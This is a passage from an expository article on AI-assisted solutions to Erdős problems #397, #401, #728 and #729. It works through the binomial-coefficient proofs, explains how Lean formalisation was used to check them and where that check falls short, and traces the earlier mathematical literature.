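and by Legendre's formula this is at most a constant times log m, while the allowance is n = 2m. In the example with m near 10^1000, the exponent of 2 in the denominator is close to 10,000, against an allowance of about 2·10^1000. So any m that works for #729 works here too, and one only has to turn the statement around. Instead of fixing C and asking which primes to ignore, fix the first r primes and ask how large C can be.

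How large f(r) can be depends on the first prime that is not exempt, q = p_(r+1). Any f(r) below (q−1)/(2 log q) works, and none above (q−1)/log q does. With the twelve primes up to 37 exempt, q is 41, so f(r) can be 5.38 but not 10.78. By the prime number theorem, q is roughly r log r for large r, so the largest possible f(r) lies between about r/2 and r. It therefore tends to infinity, which is all #401 requires. According to *Problem #401*, another copy of a page from Bloom's site, Barreto and Leeham used essentially the same construction for #401 as for #729.

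### Almost every n, but not every large n

Erdős and Graham's wording of #401 doesn't make clear whether they wanted infinitely many n or all large n. Erdős and colleagues had raised the same point about #729 in 1975, asking in brackets whether it might hold for all large n.

For #729, the proof works for almost every n. It covers almost all even numbers directly, because it sets n = 2m and works for almost all m. For odd numbers, if a and b work for 2m with a gap of k+1, they also work for 2m+1 with a gap of k, because (2m+1)! is a multiple of (2m)!. The gap is a multiple of log n, so starting with a slightly larger multiple makes up for the lost 1.

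But it isn't true for every large n. *Problem #401* records a counterexample that Sothanaphan found with ChatGPT, and it applies to both problems. Let q be a prime that is not exempt and take

n = q^j − 1.

All the digits of n in base q are q−1, so adding a and n−a never produces a carry, whatever a is. By Kummer's theorem, n! then contains exactly as many factors of q as a!·(n−a)!. If q is to be absent from the denominator, b! can't contain more factors of q than (n−a)! does, so b must be smaller than the next multiple of q after n−a. The gap is the difference between b and n−a, which makes it at most q−1. (A value of a above n is no help, because a! then contains the factor n+1 = q^j and already has too many factors of q.)

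For example, when q = 3 and n = 80, the gap must be at most 2 to keep 3 out of the denominator, while log 80 is about 4.4. Since q stays fixed as j grows, log n eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the gap. These n are very rare, with only one for each power of q.

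## The identity that answers #397

Problem #397 needs no estimates and no "almost all". Its answer is a formula, which Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* states as follows. Take any whole number a ≥ 2 and let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

C(2a,a)·C(4a+4,2a+2)·C(2c,c) = C(2a+2,a+1)·C(4a,2a)·C(2c+2,c+1).

The index of C(2m,m) is m. The indices on the left are a, 2a+2 and c, and those on the right are a+1, 2a and c+1, so each index on the left can be paired with one on the right that differs from it by one or two. This makes the proof short, because the ratio of two neighbouring central binomial coefficients is a simple fraction.

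### The proof

Write r(m) for the factor by which the coefficient grows when its index goes from m to m+1. Going from (2m)! to (2m+2)! multiplies the numerator by (2m+1)(2m+2), and the two copies of m! in the denominator each gain a factor m+1. Hence

r(m) = C(2m+2,m+1)/C(2m,m) = (2m+1)(2m+2)/(m+1)² = 2(2m+1)/(m+1) = 4 − 2/(m+1).

For example, r(2) = 20/6 = 10/3, which is 4 − 2/3.

Now divide both sides of the identity by C(2c,c), C(2a+2,a+1) and C(4a,2a). On the right this leaves r(c). On the left, C(4a+4,2a+2)/C(4a,2a) is two steps of growth, from index 2a to 2a+1 and then to 2a+2, so it equals r(2a)·r(2a+1). The remaining fraction C(2a,a)/C(2a+2,a+1) is 1/r(a). The identity therefore says that

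r(2a)·r(2a+1)/r(a) = r(c).

The three ratios on the left are

r(2a) = 2(4a+1)/(2a+1), r(2a+1) = (4a+3)/(a+1), r(a) = 2(2a+1)/(a+1).

The factors 2 and a+1 cancel, which leaves

(4a+1)(4a+3)/(2a+1)².

The numerator is (4a+2)² − 1, or 4(2a+1)² − 1, so the whole expression equals

4 − 1/(2a+1)².

Since r(c) = 4 − 2/(c+1), the two are equal exactly when c+1 = 2(2a+1)² = 8a² + 8a + 2. This gives c = 8a² + 8a + 1, the value in the formula, which completes the proof.

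Aletheia's proof, as Feng and colleagues print it, is the same calculation written in terms of k = a+1, for k ≥ 3. In its raw output, the agent checked the identity at much greater length, and the team cut most of that check.

### The case a = 2

With a = 2, c is 32 + 16 + 1 = 49. The indices are 2, 6 and 49 on the left and 3, 4 and 50 on the right:

6·924·C(98,49) = 20·70·C(100,50).

Both sides are numbers of 33 digits, but one doesn't have to compute them. The four small coefficients give

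6·924/(20·70) = 5544/1400 = 3.96,

and r(49) = 4 − 2/50 = 3.96.

One can also check this equality prime by prime, by counting carries.

| Prime p | Carries for 2, 6, 49 | Carries for 3, 4, 50 | Total on each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

For primes from 13 upwards, only 49 and 50 can produce carries, and they produce equally many because r(49) = 99/25 has no prime factors except 3, 5 and 11. The totals match at every prime, although the individual entries look unrelated. At p = 3, for instance, all four carries on the right come from 50. This solution would be hard to find by looking at carries.

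This single equality already settles the point that Erdős left open in 1964, but #397 takes infinitely many.

### Why a starts at 2

The problem requires all the indices to be different. For a = 1 the formula gives a true equation,

2·70·C(34,17) = 6·6·C(36,18),

but a+1 and 2a are both 2, so the index 2 appears twice on the right. For a ≥ 2 we have

a < a+1 < 2a < 2a+2 < c < c+1,

and no two indices coincide.

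| a | Indices on the left | Indices on the right | r(c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 4, 17 | 2, 2, 18 | 4 − 1/9 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 49 | 3, 4, 50 | 4 − 1/25 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 97 | 4, 6, 98 | 4 − 1/49 |
| 4 | 4, 10, 161 | 5, 8, 162 | 4 − 1/81 |
| 5 | 5, 12, 241 | 6, 10, 242 | 4 − 1/121 |

Different values of a give different values of c, and therefore different equations, so there are infinitely many solutions.

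### Turning the search into an equation in integers

The proof takes the formula as given and checks it. The formula can also be derived in a fairly natural way, though the model may not have found it that way.

In any solution, the largest indices on the two sides must be close together. Let t be the largest index overall. There is always a prime between t and 2t, and the largest such prime, p, divides C(2t,t). It must therefore also divide some coefficient on the other side, whose index must be at least p/2. For t = 50, p is 97, so the other side needs an index of 49 or more. The simplest choice is t−1, which suggests looking at ratios of neighbouring coefficients.

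All but the first few of these ratios are close to 4, so it makes sense to put equally many of them on each side. Suppose we look for whole numbers x, u and v with

r(x)·r(x+1) = r(u)·r(v).

The coefficient with index x+1 cancels on the left because it is the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of the next. So any solution gives an equality with three central binomial coefficients on each side.

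Take x = 4. Then r(4)·r(5) = 3.6·(11/3) = 13.2, and with U = u+1 and V = v+1 the equation becomes

(4 − 2/U)(4 − 2/V) = 13.2.

Clearing the fractions and collecting terms turns this into

(7U − 20)(7V − 20) = 330.

So we only need to check the ways of writing 330 as a product of two numbers that both leave remainder 1 on division by 7. Two negative factors can't work, since the largest product they can give here is 169, which leaves 15·22 and 1·330. The first gives U = 5 and V = 6, which is r(4)·r(5) again. The second gives U = 3 and V = 50, so u = 2 and v = 49, which is the case a = 2 of the identity.

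Repeating this for each x from 1 to 9 gives only the trivial solution when x is odd, and one more solution, u = a and v = c, when x is an even number 2a.

There is a reason u is half of x. The ratio r(a) falls short of 4 by 2/(a+1), while r(2a) and r(2a+1) each fall short by about half as much. These shortfalls nearly cancel in the quotient r(2a)·r(2a+1)/r(a), which falls short of 4 by only 1/(2a+1)². A single ratio r(c) can be this close to 4 only if c is large, about 8a². Luckily, the quotient's shortfall is exactly 1 divided by a whole number. If the numerator had been 3, c would usually not have been a whole number.

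The factors show the same thing from another side. Moving from C(2c,c) to C(2c+2,c+1) brings in the new odd factor 2c+1. If 2c+1 were prime, nothing on the other side could supply it. But here

2c + 1 = (4a+1)(4a+3),

and these are the two odd factors that come in when the index moves from 2a to 2a+2. For a = 2 this is 99 = 9·11.

### Further families

According to *Problem #397*, the forum user SharkyKesa has posted further families of solutions in the comments. The page also mentions an earlier construction by the mathematician Noam Elkies.

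One can get more families from the identity itself by multiplying it for neighbouring values of a. For a = 3 and a = 4 the left sides together have the indices 3, 8, 97, 4, 10, 161, and the right sides have 4, 6, 98, 5, 8, 162. The indices 4 and 8 occur on both sides and cancel. What remains is an equality with four coefficients on each side, with indices

3, 10, 97, 161 on the left and 5, 6, 98, 162 on the right.

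To check it, compute 20·184,756/(252·924), which is 15.8692 to four decimals, and so is r(97)·r(161).

The same cancellation works for longer runs. Let c₁, …, c_j be the values of c in the identities for a, a+1, …, a+j−1. When these identities are multiplied together and common terms cancel, the indices a, 2a+2j and c₁, …, c_j remain on the left, and a+j, 2a and c₁+1, …, c_j+1 remain on the right. These indices are all different if a is larger than j. Each side has j+2 coefficients, so for every k ≥ 3 there are infinitely many solutions with exactly k coefficients on each side.

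### One formula against almost all numbers

Both #397 and #729 ask whether something happens infinitely often, but the proofs establish this in different ways. The proof of #397 uses a formula that holds for every whole number a. Anyone who can multiply out brackets can check all the cases at once, then confirm individual cases with a calculator.

The proof for #729 gives no formula for m. Like the proof of #728 that Sothanaphan wrote up, it only shows that failures are too rare to account for all the candidates. For a given C, one could find examples by computer by trying large random values of m, since nearly all of them work, but this would only ever produce finitely many. The estimates in the proof show that there are infinitely many, and to trust this, a reader has to follow them through every range of primes and check that "large enough" never depends on something it shouldn't.

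In return, the counting argument shows that solutions are much more common than the equalities the identity produces. Since c+1 is 2(2a+1)², only 352 of those equalities have all their indices below a million.

The carries argument is also easier to adapt than the identity. It produces more carries than it needs, which let the same argument work for #728, #729 and #401. The identity is an exact equality, and replacing c with c+1 in the formula makes it false for every a.

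A formal proof of the identity is also light work. Lean's mathematical library already contains the formula for r(m) as a theorem, in the form

(n+1)·C(2n+2,n+1) = 2(2n+1)·C(2n,n),

as library documentation hosted by the project verified-zkevm shows. Beyond that, one needs only polynomial algebra and the inequalities between the indices.

### Describing all solutions

The identity doesn't show what the other solutions look like. Yang, Togbé and Wu (2013) report in *Diophantine equations involving normalized binomial mid-coefficients* that Alzer and Fuglede posed this larger question as an open problem in 2005, for products of three rescaled coefficients C(2m,m)/4^m on each side. Every solution from the identity also solves that equation, because the indices on each side add up to 3a+c+2, so the powers of 4 cancel.

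## How the proofs were produced and checked

People contributed very little of the mathematics in these proofs. They chose the problems, passed text between the two AI systems and, for #728, had to work out what the question was. For each problem, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument in prose and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. The work on #728 is the best documented, and it led directly to #729.

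### The two attempts at #728

Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, reports that Barreto worked online with Liam Price, a hobbyist mathematician, and that they settled on a promising problem, evidently #728. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof, and Barreto gave it to Aristotle. The Decoder reported that the prose contained some minor errors, which Aristotle fixed without help. A Lean proof can't skip a step, so besides checking the proof, Aristotle had to find an argument that worked wherever the prose was wrong.

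The forum counted this first proof as a partial result because it settled only one reading of a vague question. Tao explained in a Mastodon post that Erdős had misformulated the problem. People on Bloom's site had reconstructed the intended version only in the previous few months. According to Sothanaphan, commenters in the thread agreed on what the problem should say only after Barreto's announcement.

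Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to cover the agreed version. Its answer was yes, and Aristotle turned the extended argument into the second Lean proof.

Around this time, some people believed that the second proof relied on a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant it no longer counted as the AI systems' own work. Barreto replied that this was a misunderstanding and that nobody had supplied such an observation. Tao vouched for the result as autonomous, and Sothanaphan writes that this helped settle the matter. In his own post, Tao was a little more guarded, describing #728 as solved "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt.

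The two descriptions are compatible if the feedback concerned only what to prove. The forum gave the model a target, and Barreto suggested that the existing argument might extend to it. That was some help, since he had to judge that the first attempt was worth extending. But it's much less than people contribute in the collaborations Tao described in another January post, where AI tools provide key calculations or prove single steps and people do the rest.

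Sothanaphan's paper links to three of Sothanaphan's own ChatGPT conversations, about writing up the proof and improving its constants, but not to Barreto's exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro. So in Sothanaphan's account, the claim that no human supplied an idea relies on Barreto's reply and on Tao's support for it.

Also on 6 January, Boris Alexeev, another participant in the thread, ran Aristotle on the finished Lean proof to simplify it. The result is Erdos728b.lean, in the public repository lean-proofs. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to translate this file back into ordinary mathematical prose. Because the argument went from prose to Lean and back, the published text is several steps removed from what GPT-5.2 Pro first wrote.

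ChatGPT wrote much of that paper's text. Sothanaphan checked everything by hand, about as carefully as he would check his own journal submission. The paper lists which part of the Lean file corresponds to each of its lemmas, but the match isn't perfect. For instance, the Lean proof uses a lemma about how evenly remainders are spread, which the prose version states but never needs. Lean checked the file but not the prose, so readers of the prose have to rely on Sothanaphan's check or work through the steps themselves.

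### How #729 followed

Barreto and Leeham solved #729 four days later. *Problem #729* doesn't record which of them did what, and it includes no prompt or running time.

Sothanaphan and Bloom differ slightly on how the proofs were found. Sothanaphan writes that #729 and #401 were solved "again autonomously by AI", and that people noticed afterwards that modifications of the #728 argument would also work. Bloom's page gives such a modification as the solution itself. If Barreto and Leeham put the #728 proof in the prompt, the model already had a method that needed only a small change, but if they gave it only the question, it had to come up with the method again. Having the old proof would have made the task much easier, though the prompt would still have contained mostly the AI systems' own earlier work.

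Leeham is almost certainly Liam Price. Varsity and Quanta Magazine both name Price as Barreto's partner, and *List of conjectures by Paul Erdős*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, credits #728 to the two of them. Nature also describes Price's earlier solutions as joint work with Barreto. Sothanaphan thanks Leeham, but not Price, among the participants in the #728 thread. If Price took part, it must have been under a username, and "Leeham" sounds much like "Liam". This is an inference, since none of these sources explicitly identifies Leeham as Price.

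A later problem gives some idea of how Price works. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he solved #1196 in April 2026 with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. A commenter copied out the prompt in pr337h4m's thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. It told the model not to search the internet, presumably so that the model wouldn't look for an existing solution or discover that the problem was open. It presented the task as a test of writing "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs" and asked for a complete proof or disproof. Its only mathematical content was the problem and the name of its subject area. The model worked for 80 minutes.

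Price has said that another problem, #851, by contrast, took more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning. People may call a solution autonomous in either case, as long as nobody supplies a mathematical idea, but a person who asks for a continuation has still judged that the work so far deserves another try. It isn't clear from Bloom's page or Sothanaphan's account whether #729 was closer to #1196 or to #851.

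### Fifteen minutes for #397

As far as the reports show, Somani worked on #397 alone. According to *GPT-5.2 Solves Erdős Problems* (2026), a news post by the marketing agency Delante, he entered the problem and GPT-5.2 Pro returned a full proof after about 15 minutes. Çelebi's headline gives the same time. Somani then had Aristotle write the Lean version. Harvey describes the same sequence.

The 15 minutes cover only the model's successful run, not choosing the problem, producing the Lean proof, or any failed runs. The process was still much simpler than for #728, because nobody had to reinterpret the question and the first answer was complete.

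### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the final theorem, the definitions it uses and the axioms it depends on.

The axioms matter because Lean lets an author assume any statement without proof. An author could declare the hardest lemma of #728 an axiom and derive the theorem from it, and Lean would accept the file. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean then gives a warning but still processes the rest of the file.

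A one-line command detects both shortcuts by printing every axiom on which a theorem depends, including the one that "sorry" introduces. Proofs built on Lean's mathematical library normally depend on at most three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, allows picking an element from a collection known to be non-empty. The third concerns quotients, which treat different objects as the same. If the command prints any other axiom, the proof has a gap or an extra assumption.

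The meaning of the theorem is harder to check, because no program can compare a Lean statement with what Erdős had in mind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that built a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems in Lean, says a solution that passes Lean's checks can be trusted so long as the problem is formalised correctly. Formal statements of 50 of these problems already existed in Google DeepMind's collection, *Formal Conjectures*, whose introduction warns that statements without proofs may be inaccurate. Trying to prove a statement is a good way to find mistakes in it, since a wrong version often turns out to be impossible or far too easy to prove, but an open problem doesn't get this test until someone attempts it.

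Alexeev had come across such a case in November 2025, when he ran Aristotle on problem #124. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Aristotle proved the version without the hypothesis within hours, because it follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. The Lean proof was correct, but the harder problem Erdős had meant remained open.

Google DeepMind's page on #728 gives the problem both in words and as a formal statement in Lean. In the worded version, C and C′ are any two positive numbers, and the gap k = a+b−n must lie between C log n and C′ log n. Read literally, this allows C = 2 and C′ = 1, in which case no gap qualifies and the answer is no. The Lean version therefore adds the condition C′ > C.

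The Lean statement also writes k! as (a+b−n)!. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a+b were smaller than n, the formula would use 0! = 1 without raising an error. That can't happen here, because the statement separately requires a+b to exceed n + C log n.

The Lean version is no weaker than Sothanaphan's theorem, even though it requires only one triple a, b, n for each choice of C and C′ and the theorem gives infinitely many. The range from C to C′ contains infinitely many intervals that don't overlap. Between 1 and 2, for example, there are the intervals from 1 to 1.5, from 1.5 to 1.75, and so on. The Lean statement provides a triple for each interval, with k/log n inside it, and these triples are all different because the intervals don't overlap.

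Alexeev used Aristotle to do the Lean formalisation that this page mentions. His file is in the Lean 4.24.0 part of lean-proofs, and the check is best rerun with that version because updates to Lean and its library can break older proofs. In January, the news site AIgazine reported that a list of AI results included #729 as a full solution in Lean.

### When to choose the prime bound in #729

For #729, the most delicate point in a formal statement is the order of "for every" and "there exists". Bloom's page asks for a denominator containing "only primes ≪_C 1". The symbol ≪ means "at most a constant times", and the small C means that this constant may depend on C but on nothing else. Written out in full, with P for the bound on the primes, the statement is:

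For every C > 0 there is a P such that, for infinitely many n, there are a and b with a + b > n + C log n for which no prime above P divides the denominator of n!/(a!·b!).

The number N expresses "infinitely many": however large N is, there must be an example beyond it. P is chosen after C but before N, so the same P must work for all N. Choosing P before C or after N would give a different statement. Sothanaphan keeps to this order in the derivation, first fixing the constant c in k = ⌊c log m⌋ and then looking for a threshold that depends only on c.

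| When one chooses P | Order | Is the statement true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before C | There exists P; for every C; for every N; there exist a, b, n | No |
| After C, before N | For every C; there exists P; for every N; there exist a, b, n | Yes, and this is #729 |
| After N | For every C; for every N; there exists P; there exist a, b, n | Yes, trivially |

The top row is false because any prime that does not divide the denominator limits the gap. If P = 100 for every C, the prime 101 limits the gap to about 21.7 log n, so the bound already fails for C = 22. For any other P, a prime larger than P rules out large C in the same way.

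In the bottom row, P can depend on N, which makes the question trivial. Any particular denominator has only finitely many prime factors, so if P is chosen last, it can be larger than all of them. For example, if a = b = n for some large n ≥ N, the gap is n, far more than C log n, and the fraction is 1/n!. Its denominator has no prime factor above n, so P = n works.

Leaving out N altogether causes an even worse problem, because the single triple a = b = n = 1 would then answer the question for every C. Its gap is 1 and log n is 0, so the gap exceeds C log n for every C, and the fraction is 1. The formal statement of #728 can safely require only one triple because it also has an upper limit on the gap, which rules out n = 1.

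The fraction n!/(a!·b!) can also be formalized incorrectly. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so the earlier example 10!/(8!·6!) = 1/8 would become 0. Since 0 has denominator 1, the condition on primes would then hold trivially. The formal statement has to use rational numbers or compare the exponents of each prime directly.

Lean would not detect any of these mistakes, because it accepts a correct proof even if the statement proved is the wrong one. To confirm that a Lean file settles #729, a reader therefore has to check a few lines near its end, which requires understanding #729 quite well.

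### Why #397 needs less care

The statement of #397 has no logarithms, fractions, or constants that depend on one another. To express that there are infinitely many solutions, it is enough to say that for every N there are two disjoint finite sets of whole numbers, at least one of which has a member above N, such that the products of the corresponding central binomial coefficients are equal. A set can't contain the same index twice, and disjointness keeps an index from appearing on both sides.

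The Lean statement can still contain errors, but most are harmless. For example, Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and C(0,0) is 1, so adding the index 0 to either side of an equality doesn't change it. This turns each solution into at most three, so a finite number of solutions stays finite. The condition that the sets have no common member is essential, because without it any set paired with itself would be a solution.

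Google DeepMind's page, like the original statement of the question, calls the indices m_i and n_j "distinct", which could mean that all of them are different or only that no index on the left also occurs on the right. Somani's identity satisfies the stricter condition, so the answer is no on either reading.

The Lean proof for #397 is hardly necessary, because a reader can confirm the identity by hand in a few minutes, and Aletheia had found the same one independently. Checking the estimates behind #729 by machine saves a lot of work.

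### Which proofs Terence Tao read

Tao, a Fields Medalist, played different roles for different problems, though many reports on the January solutions say he gave the final approval.

Tao took part in the discussion of #728, and his remark about the estimate that limits k shows that he followed the argument closely. Sothanaphan also thanks him for suggesting further ideas and finding related literature. Tao vouched for the autonomy of the result and presented it as a milestone on Mastodon, though most of that thread is about how quickly people can now write and rewrite an exposition with AI. He found one of the AI-assisted write-ups "still somewhat clunky", as The Decoder quotes him, and a later version close to an acceptable standard for a research paper. These comments were about the writing, while the assurance that the proof is correct came from checking it in Lean.

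Neither Bloom's page nor Sothanaphan's paper mentions Tao checking the proof of #729. Sothanaphan calls the solution autonomous but does not name anyone who vouched for it as Tao had for #728.

For #397, the claim that Tao approved the proof comes from news reports. Harvey writes that Tao "accepted" it, and Delante writes that Tao confirmed it was correct once the Lean proof existed. Google DeepMind's page credits Somani and doesn't mention Tao. It's quite possible that Tao checked the identity, which would have taken him very little time, but the result doesn't depend on whether he did.

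Tao called one of Somani's solutions with GPT-5.2 Pro "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* makes clear that this stronger remark was about #281, though it is easy to mistake for a comment on #397.

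## Earlier mathematics close to the two answers

By 1975, mathematicians had published nearly everything needed to prove #729. A 2013 journal article gives infinitely many solutions to #397, though in a slightly different form and without connecting them to Erdős's question.

### Aufgabe 557

The logarithmic bound on the gap comes from a problem that Erdős set in 1968 in the Swiss journal *Elemente der Mathematik*, under the heading Aufgabe 557 ("Problem 557"). He also observed that the bound has the right order of magnitude. The published solutions, as Sothanaphan summarises them, prove a strong form of this observation. For a small enough constant c > 0 and k = ⌊c log m⌋, the whole product

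(m+1)(m+2)…(m+k)

divides C(2m,m) for almost all m.

For the triples with n = 2m, b = m and a = m+k, this is exact divisibility, so it answers #729 for every C below c. It also answers #728 when C₁ and C₂ are both below c, because a number that divides n! also divides n!·k!. Both problems were therefore open only for larger constants.

Erdős and colleagues stated the "almost all" result in 1975, in the paragraph just before the two problems. They then asked whether n!·k!/(a!·b!) can be a whole number when a+b > n + c log n, without saying how large c should be. If a small c is enough, their previous paragraph already contains the answer, so they presumably meant larger values. This may be part of the reason #728 was so hard to interpret.

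For larger constants, exact divisibility fails at the prime 2, and one needs to know how many carries the other primes produce. The same paper estimates this a page or two before the problems. For a prime p and nearly all n up to x, the highest power of p that divides C(2n,n) lies between n^(1/2−ε) and n^(1/2+ε). The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of base-p digits of x grows. The exponent of p is therefore usually close to log n/(2 log p), which means that about half the base-p digits of n produce a carry.

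That is strong enough for #729. For the primes up to a constant times log x, r is at least about log x/log log x. The share of exceptions at each prime is then far smaller than 1/log x, so almost every n remains after removing the exceptions at all these primes. Sothanaphan's last appendix also shows that half the digits carry, and describes this as its one key new idea, meaning new compared with the #728 proof.

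So the mathematicians who posed the question already had the main estimate. To finish, they would have needed only an upper bound on the exponent of p in (m+1)…(m+k), which takes a few lines. They introduced this part of the paper as "a few random remarks", and they quite likely never tried seriously to answer #729.

### Pomerance's theorem of 2015

Pomerance proved in 2015 that, for each fixed k ≥ 1, the number m+k divides C(2m,m) for almost all m. The proof is structured much like the AI systems' proof of #728. It splits the primes at 2k and handles the large ones using the last digits of m.

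For a small prime p, let D be the number of base-p digits of the numbers considered. Pomerance shows that very few m produce at most D/(5 log D) carries, and that very few m have an m+k with more than D/(5 log D) factors of p. For all other m, the carries outnumber the factors of p in m+k. The two exceptions correspond, respectively, to the two kinds of failure in the proof of #728, too few large digits and spikes.

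The threshold D/(5 log D) is low, but it would be enough for #728. In the earlier example with m near 10^1000 and k = 11,517, it guarantees about 16 carries in base 101, while the exponent of 101 in C(m+k,k) is usually about 2. For #729, 16 carries aren't enough, because they must also cover the 115 factors of 101 in k!. That problem needs a fixed proportion of the digits to carry, as in the 1975 estimate or the AI proof.

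Pomerance remarks after the proof that one can adapt it to the whole product (m+1)…(m+k), and even let k grow slowly with m. The threshold limits how fast k can grow. For m near 10^1000, the threshold guarantees about 82 carries in base 2, and the product contains roughly k factors of 2, so k has to stay below 82. The solutions to Aufgabe 557 allow k to be a fixed multiple of log m.

The 2015 theorem follows from those solutions in one line. Once c log m is larger than k, m+k is one of the factors in a product that almost always divides C(2m,m). Pomerance writes that his results, "while not particularly deep", appear to be new, and he cites the 1975 paper but not Aufgabe 557. Although he is an expert on this subject, he had not noticed that a stronger theorem had been in print for decades, in a problems column and in a remark without proof, where it was easy to miss.

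### The search for an earlier solution

After the second proof of #728, the forum user KoishiChan searched the literature for an earlier solution. KoishiChan had often found one for other problems that AI systems seemed to have solved, but found none this time. Sothanaphan also credits Tao with finding extra literature, and points out that a search can't rule out an earlier solution.

Some recent work on central binomial coefficients concerns numbers with few carries, whereas the proofs of #728 and #729 need numbers with many. Ronald Graham offered $1,000 for settling whether infinitely many C(2n,n) have no factor 3, 5 or 7, which happens exactly when n produces no carries in any of those three bases. Pomerance's 2015 paper gives the examples 1, 10, 756 and 3160. Croot, Mousavi and Schmidt in 2024, and Bloom and Croot in 2025, constructed numbers with few carries in several bases at once.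 Such numbers are hard to construct because a typical number has carries in about half its places. Nearly every number has enough carries for the proofs of #728 and #729.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, co-wrote the 2025 paper. He knew this area well and still listed #728 and #729 as open, which suggests that no solution was widely known.

There is no sign that anyone searched separately for an earlier solution to #729. Sothanaphan describes KoishiChan's search only in connection with #728, and *Problem #729* mentions neither a search nor an earlier solution. The two problems come from the same page of the same paper, so somebody going through the papers that cite it would probably have noticed a solution to either. But a result on carries that implies #729 without mentioning factorials would be much easier to miss.

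### Pomerance's note of January 2026

Forum participants also asked Pomerance about the proof of #728. He replied on 11 January that modifying his 2015 argument should give a similar result. The modification needed one extra lemma, the same bound on a run of consecutive numbers that the AI proof uses. He then wrote up the extension, first under the title *A Remark on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. He already knew about the AI proof when he wrote the note, so it is not an independent discovery, but it does show that the extension was a small step for someone who knew the 2015 method.

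Pomerance doesn't mention #729 in the note, but with little change to the proofs, its estimates also settle that problem if k may be a larger multiple of log m. For primes above 3, the note guarantees carries in at least 0.39 of the places, so p stays out of the denominator if (p−1)/log p > C/0.39. For C = 5, this rules out every prime above 47. The corresponding bound is 167 with the constants in the first AI proof and 37 with the best constants.

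Pomerance treats the prime 3 separately. Only a third of base-3 digits are large enough to carry by themselves, so he groups the digits in threes and counts the carries within each group, which includes some of the carries that depend on an earlier carry. The average is 34/27 carries per group, or about 0.42 per digit.

The following table sets the steps of the AI proof against their earlier sources.

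| Step | Earlier source |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the exponent of p from carries | Kummer, 1852 |
| Triples with n = 2m, b = m, a = m+k | Erdős and colleagues, 1975 |
| Primes above 2k | Pomerance, 2015 |
| Many carries at every small prime | Erdős and colleagues, 1975 |
| Spikes are rare | Pomerance, 2015, for a single factor m+k |
| Bound for a run of consecutive numbers | None named |

Neither Sothanaphan nor Pomerance names an earlier source for the last step, but a lemma this short and useful was probably already known.

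Sothanaphan gives two differences from the 2015 theorem. The number of factors grows with m, and the divisor is the binomial coefficient C(m+k,k) instead of a single number m+k. The solutions to Aufgabe 557 already had a growing number of factors. The binomial coefficient makes large constants possible in #728, because dividing by k! removes most of the small prime factors.

That help is missing in #729. The new step is that the carries outnumber the factors of p in k! for every sufficiently large prime p. This takes one line to prove given the carry count, but it seems nobody had written it down.

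### Elkies's construction for #397

The first results on products of central binomial coefficients ruled out certain equalities. Leo Moser showed that one such coefficient is never the product of two others, as Carlitz notes in his review of Erdős's 1964 paper in *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös*. Erdős extended Moser's result to products of any length and asked about equalities between two such products.

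Somebody later asked essentially the same question as #397 on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematics. Noam Elkies replied with a construction that produces solutions. According to *Problem #397*, it was unclear in January 2026 whether the construction produces infinitely many, although Bloom believed that it could. Google DeepMind's page has the same remark.

One solution would settle the point Erdős left open in 1964, but a construction that might produce only a few solutions can't decide #397. Judging by Bloom's page, Elkies had part of the answer before Somani, and possibly all of it.

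### A family of solutions from 2013

The paper by Yang and colleagues concerns the normalised coefficients

μ(m) = C(2m,m)/4^m.

If two products of μ are equal, the corresponding products of the original coefficients are equal exactly when the indices on both sides have the same sum, because the powers of 4 cancel only in that case.

The families with three coefficients on each side in the paper fail this test. One of its examples has the indices 4, 5 and 10 on the left and 3, 6 and 11 on the right. The products of μ are equal, but the sums are 19 and 20, and the original coefficients give

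70·252·184,756 = 3,259,095,840 and 20·924·705,432 = 13,036,383,360.

The second number is four times the first. The same thing happens throughout these families because the sums always differ by 1.

The paper then builds solutions with four coefficients on each side, and one of its families passes. For any whole number j ≥ 1, the indices are

70j−2, 105j−4, 60j−3, 84j−3 on the left and 70j−3, 105j−3, 60j−2, 84j−4 on the right.

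The indices on each side add up to 319j−12. In increasing order, the eight indices are 60j−3, 60j−2, 70j−3, 70j−2, 84j−4, 84j−3, 105j−4 and 105j−3, so they are all different.

One can check the equality with the ratios of neighbouring coefficients, r(m) = 2(2m+1)/(m+1). Each index on the left differs by one from an index on the right, so dividing the coefficients in pairs reduces the claim to

r(70j−3)·r(84j−4) = r(105j−4)·r(60j−3).

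The ratios on the left are

r(70j−3) = 5(28j−1)/(35j−1), r(84j−4) = 14(24j−1)/(3(28j−1)),

and those on the right are

r(105j−4) = 14(30j−1)/(3(35j−1)), r(60j−3) = 5(24j−1)/(30j−1).

In the first product 28j−1 cancels, and in the second 30j−1 does. Both products are

70(24j−1)/(3(35j−1)).

With j = 1, the indices are 68, 101, 57 and 81 on the left and 67, 102, 58 and 80 on the right. The indices on each side add up to 307, and both products of ratios are 805/51, or about 15.78.

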